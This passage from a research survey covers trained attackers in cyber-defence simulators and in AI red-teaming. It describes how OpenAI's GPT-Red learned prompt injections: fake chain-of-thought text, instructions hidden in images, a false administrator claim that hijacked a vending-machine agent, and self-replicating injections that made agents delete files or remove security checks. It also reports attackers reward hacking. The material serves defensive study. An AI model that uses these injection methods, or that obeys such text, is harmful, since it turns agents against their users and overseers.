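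The reward comes from the attacker's own records, so a high reward doesn't guarantee that the defender did badly. Masukawa and colleagues checked this in CAGE 4 and found that higher attacker rewards went with lower defender scores, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.94 depending on the defender.

#### Learning by comparison within a group

The planner learns through *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each summary, it writes eight different strategies, and each one plays a game. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

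Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for strategy i, and Aᵢ is its *advantage*. Suppose four strategies earn 1 and four earn 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training makes the planner more likely to write strategies like those that earned 3 and less likely to write ones like those that earned 1. If all eight earn the same reward, the planner learns nothing from that group.

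The comparison means the algorithm does not need to estimate how good a reward is in absolute terms, which helps because some starting situations are harder than others. Two further terms limit how much the planner can change in one update and how far it can drift from the original model.

Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each fixed CAGE 4 defender, using 150 updates, or 2,400 games, per planner. Each planner is therefore an approximate best response to a single defender.

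### What "628% worse" means

The table gives the average score of each defender, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. KEEP represents the network as a graph, the two versions of H-MARL divide the defence into smaller tasks, and MARL is a simpler team of agents. The "change" column shows how much more the four CAGE 4 defenders lost, on average, than they did against the scripted attacker.

| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL 3 | H-MARL 4 | MARL | Change | CyberWheel defender |
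|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | | 4,575 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 49% | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 183% | 2,108 |
| Untrained 7B planner, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 52% | 1,729 |
| Small network trained with PPO | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | 36% | −66 |
| Trained 7B planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 628% | 36 |

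CAGE 4 scores are losses, so they can grow by more than 100%. KEEP's loss rose from 202 points to 2,084, an increase of 930%, or about ten times the original loss. On average, defenders' losses rose by 628%, to about seven times the original.

The average gives a lot of weight to defenders that started with small losses. H-MARL 4 lost an extra 1,301 points, but this was an increase of only 138% because its loss was already large, while H-MARL 3's extra loss of 717 points was an increase of 541%. The combined loss of all four defenders rose by a factor of 4.8.

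Every defender in the table scored far better than one that does nothing, which scores −6,593 according to Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They also found that CAGE 4 deducts a point for every restoration a defender orders, which the challenge's published reward tables don't mention. These deductions made up 41% of the points KEEP lost against the scripted attacker but only 7% against a stronger one. Percentages based on the total score therefore understate how much more damage the stronger attacker did.

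CyberWheel's scoring is different because its defender earns points when the attacker falls for decoys. The defender's score fell from 4,575 to 36, a drop of over 99%.

#### Training mattered more than size

Training greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter planner. Without it, the same model increased the defenders' losses by only 183%. GPT-4o, a much more capable general model, increased them by 49%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o because Masukawa and colleagues had developed their instructions around the smaller model. But their scoring favoured the untrained models, because it left out their failed programs and counted the trained planner's. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of how an untrained model from late 2026 would do.

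Of the attackers in the study, the small network trained with PPO came closest to starting with no information, though it kept the scripted attacker's method of tracking hosts. It chose one action at a time and did much less damage than the planner in CAGE 4, despite playing more than three times as many moves in training. Against H-MARL 4, it did worse than the scripted attacker. But in CyberWheel it did slightly better than the trained planner, pushing the defender's score below zero. So a language model isn't always necessary, and its advantage in CAGE 4 may come partly from the form of the task.

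The planner rewrote only parts of a scripted attacker, and the script carried out the individual steps. In CAGE 4, the planner rewrote how the attacker chooses a host, chooses an action, and interprets what it observes. In CyberWheel, it rewrote only how the attacker chooses a target. This leaves fewer strategies to search through and directs the planner to the decisions worth changing.

### What the planner changed

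In CAGE 4, the planner learned to concentrate on hosts it already had access to, especially those it fully controlled, while the default attacker gave every host equal priority. In CyberWheel, the planner learned to give up on a host after repeated failures, because the host might be a decoy. It had to infer whether a host was a decoy from how the host behaved.

Masukawa and colleagues describe these as new behaviours that scripted attackers had failed to show. That is true of the default attackers, but the planner may have recombined ideas from its training instead of inventing its own. It began as a pretrained language model, whose training text probably included material about decoys. Its training records for CAGE 4 also came from 12 scripted attackers, including one that strongly favours hosts it fully controls and another that avoids hosts where it has often failed.

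The attacker's reward also needed a penalty for hitting decoys. CyberWheel normally rewards the attacker for disrupting a decoy and the defender for luring it there. When Masukawa and colleagues trained the planner without this penalty, the attacker hit decoys over and over, and both sides' rewards rose. The attacker was reward hacking, and a designer who looked only at its reward would have thought it was getting more dangerous.

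#### Could someone have written this attacker by hand?

Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand, with no learning and no language model, in the form that Trident's planner uses. It takes control of hosts faster than the CAGE 4 script, returns more often to hosts it controls, and spends more of its time there causing damage. It reduced H-MARL's score from −136 to −843, almost exactly as low as the trained planner did. It reduced KEEP's score from −187 to −1,116, doing about half as much damage as the planner.

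This changes the meaning of Trident's result, because the defenders' good scores depended on one weak script, and a better script alone reveals much of the problem. But better scripts are hard to write. Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP against eight other handwritten attackers from the Trident project, and seven did less damage than the standard one. They wrote their own attacker after Trident had shown that such a one was possible. A trained attacker is useful because it can find the stronger strategy without anyone knowing what to look for.

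The trained planner didn't find the worst case either. In a side experiment, Masukawa and colleagues gave the coder only one attempt to write a working program. Training became erratic, but one of three runs brought H-MARL 3 down to −1,358, compared with −850 in the table.

The defenders under attack weren't the best in the CAGE 4 competition. KEEP came fifth of 14, and none of the four teams above it released their code. Nobody has shown whether the leading entries share these weaknesses. Designers can at least stop relying on a single script, which McFadden and colleagues also criticised.

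### A learning attacker against the best places to block

Researchers can use a fixed map of possible attacks to calculate the best few points for a defender with a limited budget to block, much as PathTrace calculates the weakest path through a building. *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, tested defenses calculated this way against an attacker that learns.

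The map shows attack techniques instead of machines. It has 1,110 techniques from the MITRE catalogue and 6,653 links between them. A link means that a real group or campaign moved from one technique to the other, according to 1,031 reports. The attacker starts from one of 12 ways into an organisation and tries to get as far as encrypting the victim's data for ransom. Earlier work had calculated that blocking 25 techniques would cut every path, and had also calculated the best sets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 for defenders who couldn't block all 25.

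The learning attacker uses tabular Q-learning. It earns 1,000 points for reaching the target, loses 50 for running into a blocked technique, and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. A detour of up to 500 steps therefore loses no more points than running into one block. The attacker starts with no information about which techniques the defender has blocked. The comparison attacker chooses its steps at random, following common links more often, and retains nothing between attempts.

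Over 1,000 attempts, the learning attacker succeeded more often than the other whenever the defender blocked fewer than 25 techniques. When the defender blocked all 25, neither attacker succeeded, so the calculation was correct about how much blocking would close every path. With less blocking, some paths stay open, and an attacker that remembers its failures will find them more often. A defender who estimates the risk using attackers that don't remember their failures will underestimate how many attacks succeed.

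The results probably understate what the attacker could do by the end of training. It started by making every choice at random, and the share of random choices fell by only 0.1% per attempt, so after 1,000 attempts it was still making more than a third of its choices at random. But the defender was unusually forgiving, because a blocked attempt lowered the attacker's score without alerting anyone, and the blocks never moved. The simulation contained no machines or software, and the attacker could use only links that real intruders had already used, so it could find new combinations of known steps but no new steps.

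### From the network to the building's controls

Some attackers break into computers to affect machinery. In *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Arnab Bhattacharya and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Michigan State University trained attackers to make a simulated building uncomfortable. The attacker must first move through a small network to reach a temperature sensor. It can then falsify the readings so that the ventilation system heats or cools the room when it shouldn't.

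The attacker earns a point for each successful step through the network, minus a small penalty. Once it reaches the sensor, it earns more the further the real temperature strays outside 23°C to 25°C, but larger falsifications bring larger penalties. Each attack lasts 48 time steps. The chance that a falsification works falls from 50% at the start to 10% near the end.

The researchers compared two learning attackers with a *greedy* one, which always takes the action with the best immediate return. One learner had a model of how the building responds, and the other learned from experience alone. Over 10,000 test attacks, the greedy attacker took an average of 10.7 steps to reach the sensor, compared with 8.4 for the learner with the model and 8.7 for the learner without it. The greedy attacker stopped to collect the small reward for every possible break-in on the way.

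The learners also handled the sensor better than the greedy attacker. Late in the attack, when falsifications seldom worked, they made fewer and smaller ones, while the greedy attacker kept making heavily penalized attempts. The table shows the average reward after penalties for each number of falsification sizes available to the attacker.

| Sizes available | Learner with a model | Learner without a model | Greedy attacker |
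|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.09 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 37 | 8.09 | 7.96 | 6.39 |

With five sizes, the learner without a model did 8% better than the greedy attacker; with 37, it did 25% better and nearly matched the learner that had the model. Keeping the building's technical details secret therefore may not stop such an attack. The comparison with the greedy attacker also shows that most of the damage didn't require planning ahead.

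The experiment covered a single room with one sensor and one ventilation unit. The researchers themselves chose the success rates for the break-ins, and the attacker could never lose access it had gained. The defence followed a fixed schedule and didn't respond to the attack. No second thermometer contradicted the false readings, and no one in the room reported that the temperature was wrong.

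## What have trained attackers found in language-model agents?

A language-model agent uses tools to read email, search the web, edit files and run programs on its user's behalf. The user's instructions and the material the agent works on both reach it as text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent wrongly obeys them. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, because anyone can send an email or post a comment on a web page.

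In an *indirect* injection, the instructions are in third-party material, such as a web page or a shared file. In a *direct* injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the developer outranks the user and the user outranks anything in a document. But models learn this hierarchy from examples, so they may fail to follow it on some texts. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, would probably never be fully solved.

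An attacker can train against the real model, much as the Go attackers trained against the real KataGo. Only the inbox, files and web pages are simulated. A successful injection therefore reveals a real weakness in the model, although other safeguards might stop the attack in a finished product.

### Earlier learned attackers

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test cases for another. This produces far more tests than people can write, and reinforcement learning can then favour the tests that succeed. But an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works, so later researchers also rewarded variety. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, lists two such methods from 2024. Curiosity-driven red teaming adds a novelty bonus, and a method by Beutel and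 colleagues at OpenAI rewards attacks that differ from past ones.

OpenAI later built an attacker that could test its injections before using them. According to CyberScoop, the attacker sent each draft injection to a simulator of the target agent, received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the draft over several rounds. Outsiders can't normally see that reasoning, and OpenAI hoped that access to it would keep the company ahead of them.

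### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI made public in July 2026, started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. It could write plausible attacks before its attack training began, so unlike a random network, it didn't depend on a lucky first success. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls this the largest documented safety training run.

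OpenAI made most of the training environments by converting tasks it already used to train ordinary models. Suppose a model has to make slides from market reports. In the converted version, GPT-Red can alter one of the reports, and its goal might be to make the model send private data elsewhere or delete a folder. The data and the damage are simulated.

Under the threat model, GPT-Red can edit only a single tool response (such as one search result) or a small set of unimportant files. It can't edit the user's instruction files or change how a tool works. It typically sees the user's latest message and the original text it may edit. It can also try drafts on the defending model a limited number of times, and sometimes sees everything that model did in response.

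Each round of training begins with a task, a defender and a harmful goal. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks, some run by other language models, then decide whether the attack is valid. For example, the text may have to fit the format of the tool response or stay within a certain length. An invalid attack gets no reward. Without these checks, GPT-Red could learn to win by changing things a real attacker can't, which would be reward hacking.

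If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its task with the altered text in place. GPT-Red earns its reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and still completes the user's task. Both models then learn from the result.

Refining an attack over repeated attempts helps even a model without special training as an attacker. OpenAI let one copy of such a model make independent attempts and another use the same number of attempts to refine its attack. The second copy succeeded more often, especially when both had many attempts.

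### Why one defender wasn't enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which is called *mode collapse*. Once an attack worked reliably on that defender, the attacker earned little extra reward by learning another.

An attacker that faces several defenders with different weaknesses has a reason to learn more than one attack. Suppose there are three defenders, each with a different weakness. An attack aimed at a defender's own weakness succeeds 80% of the time, and an attack aimed at another defender's weakness succeeds 10% of the time. If the attacker uses the same attack on all three, its average success rate is (80 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 33%. If it first identifies the defender and then chooses the matching attack, it succeeds 80% of the time. With only one defender, it could reach 80% with a single attack and would have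 no reason to learn the other two.

OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders. Attacks it found for one defender often failed against others, so it had learned to adapt to its target. OpenAI also trained attackers while keeping the defender fixed. These attackers did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to collapse.

Training the defender alongside the attacker led the attacker to keep finding new strategies. Its success rate rose with each new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at beating almost every version of the defender, including old ones, so the attacker wasn't forgetting what it had learned. That result comes from a smaller controlled experiment, however, and OpenAI's evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks comes mainly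 from reading the attacks.

### What GPT-Red found

Early in training, the attacks told the defender to ignore its instructions, but later ones were more elaborate. The best-known class, which OpenAI calls *fake chain-of-thought* attacks, imitates the private reasoning that a model writes before it acts, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's text for its own earlier thoughts. These attacks worked on a wide range of models, and according to OpenAI they worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Ye and colleagues (2026) discovered them independently at about the same time, so people could find them too. The finding suggests that models judge where a text came from partly by its style, and that developers should train them not to.

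GPT-Red also learned to hide instructions in realistic images, such as a receipt from the right shop. A filter that checks only text would miss these instructions.

Some of the successes in OpenAI's direct-injection experiments exposed problems with the scoring more than with the target. An automatic program checked whether the defender had broken a rule, and attackers often looked for ambiguous cases in which a harmless request would make the program record a violation. This resembles the box surfing in hide-and-seek. Designers can use these results to improve the rule or the checker, but shouldn't count them as weaknesses in the model.

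The most realistic test involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs ran the business, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on, but it didn't know everything about the model and software behind the live agent. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

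The attack relied on a false claim that a message came from a trusted administrator. An agent that can change prices needs to verify who is giving an instruction by some means other than the text of the message. This is a single case, but it shows that an attack can carry over from a simulation to a working system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

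### People, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5

GPT-Red had an 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, in scenarios from a public competition. OpenAI removed the human attacks from these scenarios and had GPT-Red write new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition.

Training accounts for only part of this gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without trying it out did about as well as the people. When OpenAI let the same model try out attacks on the defender first, it did much better than the people. GPT-Red did better still, and it also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of tries.

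A second test shows more clearly what the training added. OpenAI had both models attack a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks and ran each model three times. The models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. Ten tasks is a small sample, but we would expect a difference only on the harder tasks if the training had taught GPT-Red a skill that persistence can't easily replace.

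OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The comparison can't easily measure this. Its scenarios specify where the attack goes and what it should achieve, so finding an entry point the designers overlooked earns no credit.

### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. This method is called *adversarial training*, and its usual weakness is that a model learns to resist little beyond the attacks it has seen. To check for this, OpenAI ranked a set of attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one dataset from each type of task, and all of the coding tasks, out of training.

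GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. What it learned clearly carried over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks, but close to half of the attacks in the hardest sets still worked. Scoring errors account for some of the shortfall.

GPT-Red also made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the competition, and fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker making 25 attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.96²⁵) of succeeding at least once. But the test left out the safeguards that surround the model in a real product, so it probably overstates the risk there.

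None of the human attacks from the competition worked against GPT-5.6, although the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success. But people had written these attacks for earlier models, so the result gives little idea of how well people could do if they wrote attacks for GPT-5.6.

Direct injections show the largest improvement. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence on this question, OpenAI trained similar defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained one, an untrained one that could rehearse, and one that learned alongside the defender. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

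OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and didn't refuse more legitimate requests.

The Go experiments are a reason to be cautious about the 4% figure, because KataGo resisted the ring attacker only until the attacker trained again. The GPT-Red in OpenAI's published results had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, so it is unknown how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained specifically to beat it. GPT-Red can adapt during a test by rehearsing, to a greater extent than the Go attacker could, so its failure is somewhat better evidence of resilience.

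### Injections that copy themselves

An injection is more dangerous if the agent that obeys it also passes it on. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI disclosed such attacks on September 25, 2026, three months after finding them. An agent that read the injection followed its instructions, then copied it into an outgoing email, a file or a message to colleagues. In some cases the agent also deleted files or removed a security check. The attacks all took place in simulation, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent copying the injection, not the injection spreading through a chain of agents.

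According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, OpenAI had made copying one of the attacker's goals by requiring the injection to make the target repeat it somewhere public. The attacker discovered only how to achieve this. A relative of GPT-Red built on the small model GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks. GPT-5.5, running as a coding agent and apparently without special training as an attacker, found the workplace-chat attack.

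Researchers had built a similar attack before OpenAI presented this type as new. In March 2024, Schneier on Security (2024) described a demonstration in which researchers wrote an email that made an AI assistant leak data and spread the email's instructions through its replies.

An attack that makes agents copy it to others can spread even if it rarely succeeds. If each infected agent sends the message to n others and each of those obeys with probability p, it infects n × p more on average. The attack dies out if this number is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. With p = 0.04, an agent that writes to ten others infects 0.4 on average, and one that writes to a hundred infects 4. A success rate that seems low enough for a single email may therefore be too high for an agent that can write to a whole company.

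Designers can reduce either p or n. OpenAI has made self-copying one of the goals in GPT-Red's training so that future models will have seen it, which should lower p. Cross recommends measures that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as requiring a person to approve bulk messages before an agent sends them, which limits n.

### How fast a trained attacker narrows

OpenAI saw mode collapse but published few measurements of it. Tava, at Microsoft, measured it in a much smaller experiment in November 2026. The attacker, a model with 14 billion parameters, tried to get another small model to comply with requests it should refuse. In each of 24 rounds, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests. A third model judged whether each attack had worked, and the attacker earned a reward only for those that had. It learned through GRPO, the same within-group comparison that Trident's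 planner used.

To measure variety, Tava used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The average distance between these lists shows how much the attacks on one request differ from each other. The measure is

diversity retained = average distance now / average distance before training

If the average distance falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the attacker has retained 0.5 of its diversity.

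Tava compared three set-ups. In one, the defender stayed fixed. In the other two, it learned after every second round, and in one of those the attacker learned at half the normal rate. All success rates below are against the original, untrained defender.

| Set-up | Diversity, round 12 | Diversity, round 24 | Success, round 12 | Success, round 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
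| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Learning defender, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

A learning defender only delayed the loss of variety in the attacks, by about six rounds, although halfway through it seemed to have prevented most of that loss. The slower attacker kept more of its variety, but at round 12 it had hardly learned to attack.

The size of the gap at round 12 is also uncertain, because Tava ran each set-up once. Three earlier runs with a learning defender retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same stage, so 0.891 was unusually high, but all four results are well above 0.496.

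The cause appears to be the reward. From the first round onwards, successful attacks were more alike than attacks overall, and an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work. Small advantages like this can build up quickly. In rounds 7 to 12 with a learning defender, attacks with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 21% for other attacks. If a style with that advantage started at 10% of all attacks, and each round copied the previous round's successes in proportion, its share would be about 16% after one round and 95% after ten. In the experiment, the most common opening made up at most 16% of attacks in rounds 7 to 11 and at least 83% in the last four rounds.

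Tava didn't test a change to the reward, so this explanation is based on correlations. It's also uncertain how well the measure captures strategy. The attacks grew longer during training, and adjusting for length raised the final figures by 0.05 to 0.14.

Tava's result is compatible with OpenAI's, because a single learning defender still gives the attacker one opponent at a time, while OpenAI's mixture always included several. A trained attacker can become more successful while its range of attacks narrows, which is a problem when it is used as a test. By round 24 the attacker looked stronger than ever, but it was trying far fewer kinds of attack, so a defence that passed the test could still be vulnerable to the ones it had dropped.

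### New strategies, or rare ones made common?

Narrowing raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches GPT-Red attacks that GPT-5.5 could not have produced, or only makes GPT-Red more likely to use attacks that GPT-5.5 would have written once in a thousand tries.

Researchers have argued about this mainly for mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure called *pass@k*. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. They concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely, and that the models had lost some solutions they had before.

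The same thing could happen with attacks. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose an untrained attacker succeeds on 5% of attempts at one goal and 1% at another, while a trained attacker succeeds on 90% of attempts at the first and never at the second. With one attempt per goal, the trained attacker reaches 45% of the goals on average and the untrained one reaches 3%. With 500 attempts per goal, the trained attacker still reaches only half of the goals, while the untrained one reaches over 99% on average.

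There have been two main replies. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and reported that it solved problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model with many attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so pass@k overstates the original model's ability. Their objection matters less for attacks, because an attack can succeed by luck and still count as a success.

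Tava's results fit the view that training amplifies what an attacker can already do. Before training, 4.3% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, and it reached 23% of the test goals within eight attempts. After training, it reached all of them. If the untrained attacker had a 4.3% chance on every goal, a hundred attempts would have reached nearly 99% of them. But its chances surely varied from goal to goal, so some goals may have been out of reach without training. The experiment didn't test this.

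GPT-Red made progress on tasks where GPT-5.5 stalled, which suggests that training can produce new attacks, though the result holds only for the budget used in that test. The Go attackers are a clearer case of a new strategy because they began as random networks and had no human games to learn from. Strictly speaking, even their training only made a rare strategy common, since a random network gives every legal sequence of moves some tiny probability. A more useful measure is how many attempts the starting model would need to find the attack. If it would need a hundred, a defender can find the attack without training anything, but if it would need a billion, training has in practice created the attack. A fair test of GPT-Red would give GPT-5.5 as much computing for repeated attempts on the harder tasks as OpenAI spent on training GPT-Red.

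## How can one tell whether a discovered attack is new and real?

A report of a newly discovered attack can contain three separate claims: that the attack works outside the simulator, that experts didn't know about it, and that finding it required learning. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others. Box surfing surprised the researchers who built the hide-and-seek game, but it worked only because of a flaw in the simulator. The leak in the partition-locked cache was a real weakness of the design, but other researchers had already published it. A trained planner found the strong attacks on CAGE 4's defenders, but Rice and colleagues then did equally well against one of those defenders with a hand-written script.

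Each claim needs its own test. *Fuzzing*, in the last row, means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see what breaks.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The attack works outside the simulator | Replay it on the real system, or on an emulation that runs real software |
| Experts didn't know about it | Search earlier work, then ask specialists to judge the attack without telling them where it came from |
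| Finding it required learning | Give random actions, exact search, fuzzing and an untrained model the same budget |

### Replaying the attack outside the simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports advice from 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, who met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good environment for training network defenders. It divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The *modelling gap* comes from turning a network into a game with observations, actions, turns and rewards, so it would remain even if the simulated network were a perfect copy.

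Abstract actions are part of the modelling gap. A simulator that reduces a break-in to one action leaves out the minutes a real one can take and the chance that it fails because the target runs a slightly different version of the software. Some simulators also give the defender information that no real monitoring tool could reliably provide, such as a list of the machines an intruder controls. The specialists complained about these "magic" observations. For an attacker, the equivalent would be the list of decoys that Masukawa and colleagues penalised their planner for trying to read.

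Even the order in which the attacker and defender move can affect the results. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders in a small version of the second CAGE challenge, where the best possible score is 0. A defender that always moved before the attacker in training scored −17.2 when tested in the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained in the opposite order dropped much less when the order was switched, from −15.8 to −21.0. Real networks don't have turns, so an attack that works only in one order has little value as a discovery.

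An environment can also be too easy. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained agents to find places where a website passes a visitor's input unsafely to its database. Some sites filtered the input first. Agents trained on both kinds of site found 88.5% of the weaknesses on unfiltered sites and 41.1% on filtered ones. Agents trained only on unfiltered sites found 88.7% and 29.8%. The two groups would have seemed equally good if they had been tested only on unfiltered sites.

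#### What happens on real software

Few researchers have run learned network agents on real software. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found only a handful of earlier studies that did so for defenders, all on networks of fewer than ten machines. They trained two defenders in a simulator, then ran them on 37 virtual machines against an automated attack tool. A defender could isolate a machine or shut it down, but was penalized for either action because it interrupted work. One defender trained without noise, and the other with 1% of attack steps missed and 1% falsely reported.

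The table shows the average cost of a two-hour attack with simulated users at work, so lower numbers are better. The guided attacker heads for the payroll server, and the exploratory one chooses machines more randomly.

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rules | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without noise | 13,205 | 14,270 |
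| Trained with noise | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Training with noise helped a great deal, but against the guided attacker, doing nothing would have led to lower costs than using any of the automated defenders. This is partly because the scoring assigned a high cost to shutdowns and the guided attacker took few valuable machines. The human result comes from only five people. Still, users' false alarms clearly caused much of the cost, raising it against the guided attacker by about 80% for the defender trained with noise and by 109% for the one trained without it.

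The attacker also did more damage to two of the three automated defenders when users were present, perhaps because those defenders were busy with false alarms. So a simulation without noise can understate the damage an attack would do as well as exaggerate it.

#### When a replay fails

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved attackers from one network simulator to others without retraining them. An attacker that won 99.1% of its games in CyberWheel won 47.4% in a similar simulator, NetSecGame, after the researchers wrote rules to translate its observations and actions. An attacker acting at random won 0.2%. In CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel, the attacker with translation rules did practically nothing and won none of its 20 games. After the researchers added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike to the attacker,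 an attacker won all 20.

A failed replay is weak evidence that an attack was never real, because the strategy may be sound but badly translated. Before dismissing an attack, a designer needs to find the step that failed and check whether the same problem would stop a real intruder.

Saika and colleagues also compared their attackers with one on an emulated network, but only by how often each type of action appeared in winning games. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixtures of actions are identical. It was 0.111 for the original attacker and about 0.086 for the translated ones. This comparison does not show that the attacks work on the emulated network, because an attacker could use the right actions in the right proportions but in the wrong order, and never get in. The researchers leave full emulation to future work.

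Designers can prepare an attacker for the move out of simulation by varying the simulation during training, so that it can't rely on the details of one network. *Mind the Gap* (2024) takes this approach, then tests attackers on virtual machines that have the same vulnerability as the training machine but different configurations. This tests whether an attacker can cope with a new configuration, not whether it can find a new vulnerability.

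Attacks on real software can also be artificial if the test conditions are artificial. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, tried to reproduce the results of eight fuzzing papers. One tool produced the reported crashes in one program only when they lowered that program's memory limit, a change that the original paper hadn't mentioned.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) tested trained programs that control simulated cars and robots. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained program completed the task in the same situation. This check excludes collisions that no driver could have avoided, but it also excludes real weaknesses that both programs share. It might exclude KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, since other Go programs have the same problem.

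### Asking people who would know

To test whether an attack is new, researchers could mix it with attacks that people invented, remove any sign of where each came from, and ask specialists which ones they recognise. Such tests are very rare. Tol and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, say that as far as they know nobody had found their attacks before, but that depends on what they had read. The closest to an expert test is the chess study in which four grandmasters tried puzzles based on AlphaZero's ideas. Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers claim novelty without testing it, and the review by McFadden and colleagues doesn't cover the problem.

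Researchers often compare an attack with something more convenient than expert knowledge. Masukawa and colleagues used scripted attackers. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares a trained attacker with the language model it started from. Its main evidence that the attacks are "genuinely novel" is their *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words. The original model's attacks had a perplexity of 8.6, and the trained attacker's had 20.0.

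This shows that training changed what the attacker writes, but not that the attacks were new to people. Nonsense or an old trick in odd wording would also have high perplexity.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a better procedure, in which AI judges rated ideas for training methods. Each judge had to search the web, name the papers it was comparing the idea with, and look for earlier work that undercut the idea before giving a high score. It gave separate ratings for how far the idea was from published work and how surprising it was, since nobody may have bothered to publish an obvious idea. Three models judged each idea twice, with 30 ideas from people as a comparison. All three judges were versions of Anthropic's Claude, so they may share blind spots, and a web search can't find what specialists know but haven't written down. The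 same procedure would still be an inexpensive first filter for attacks.

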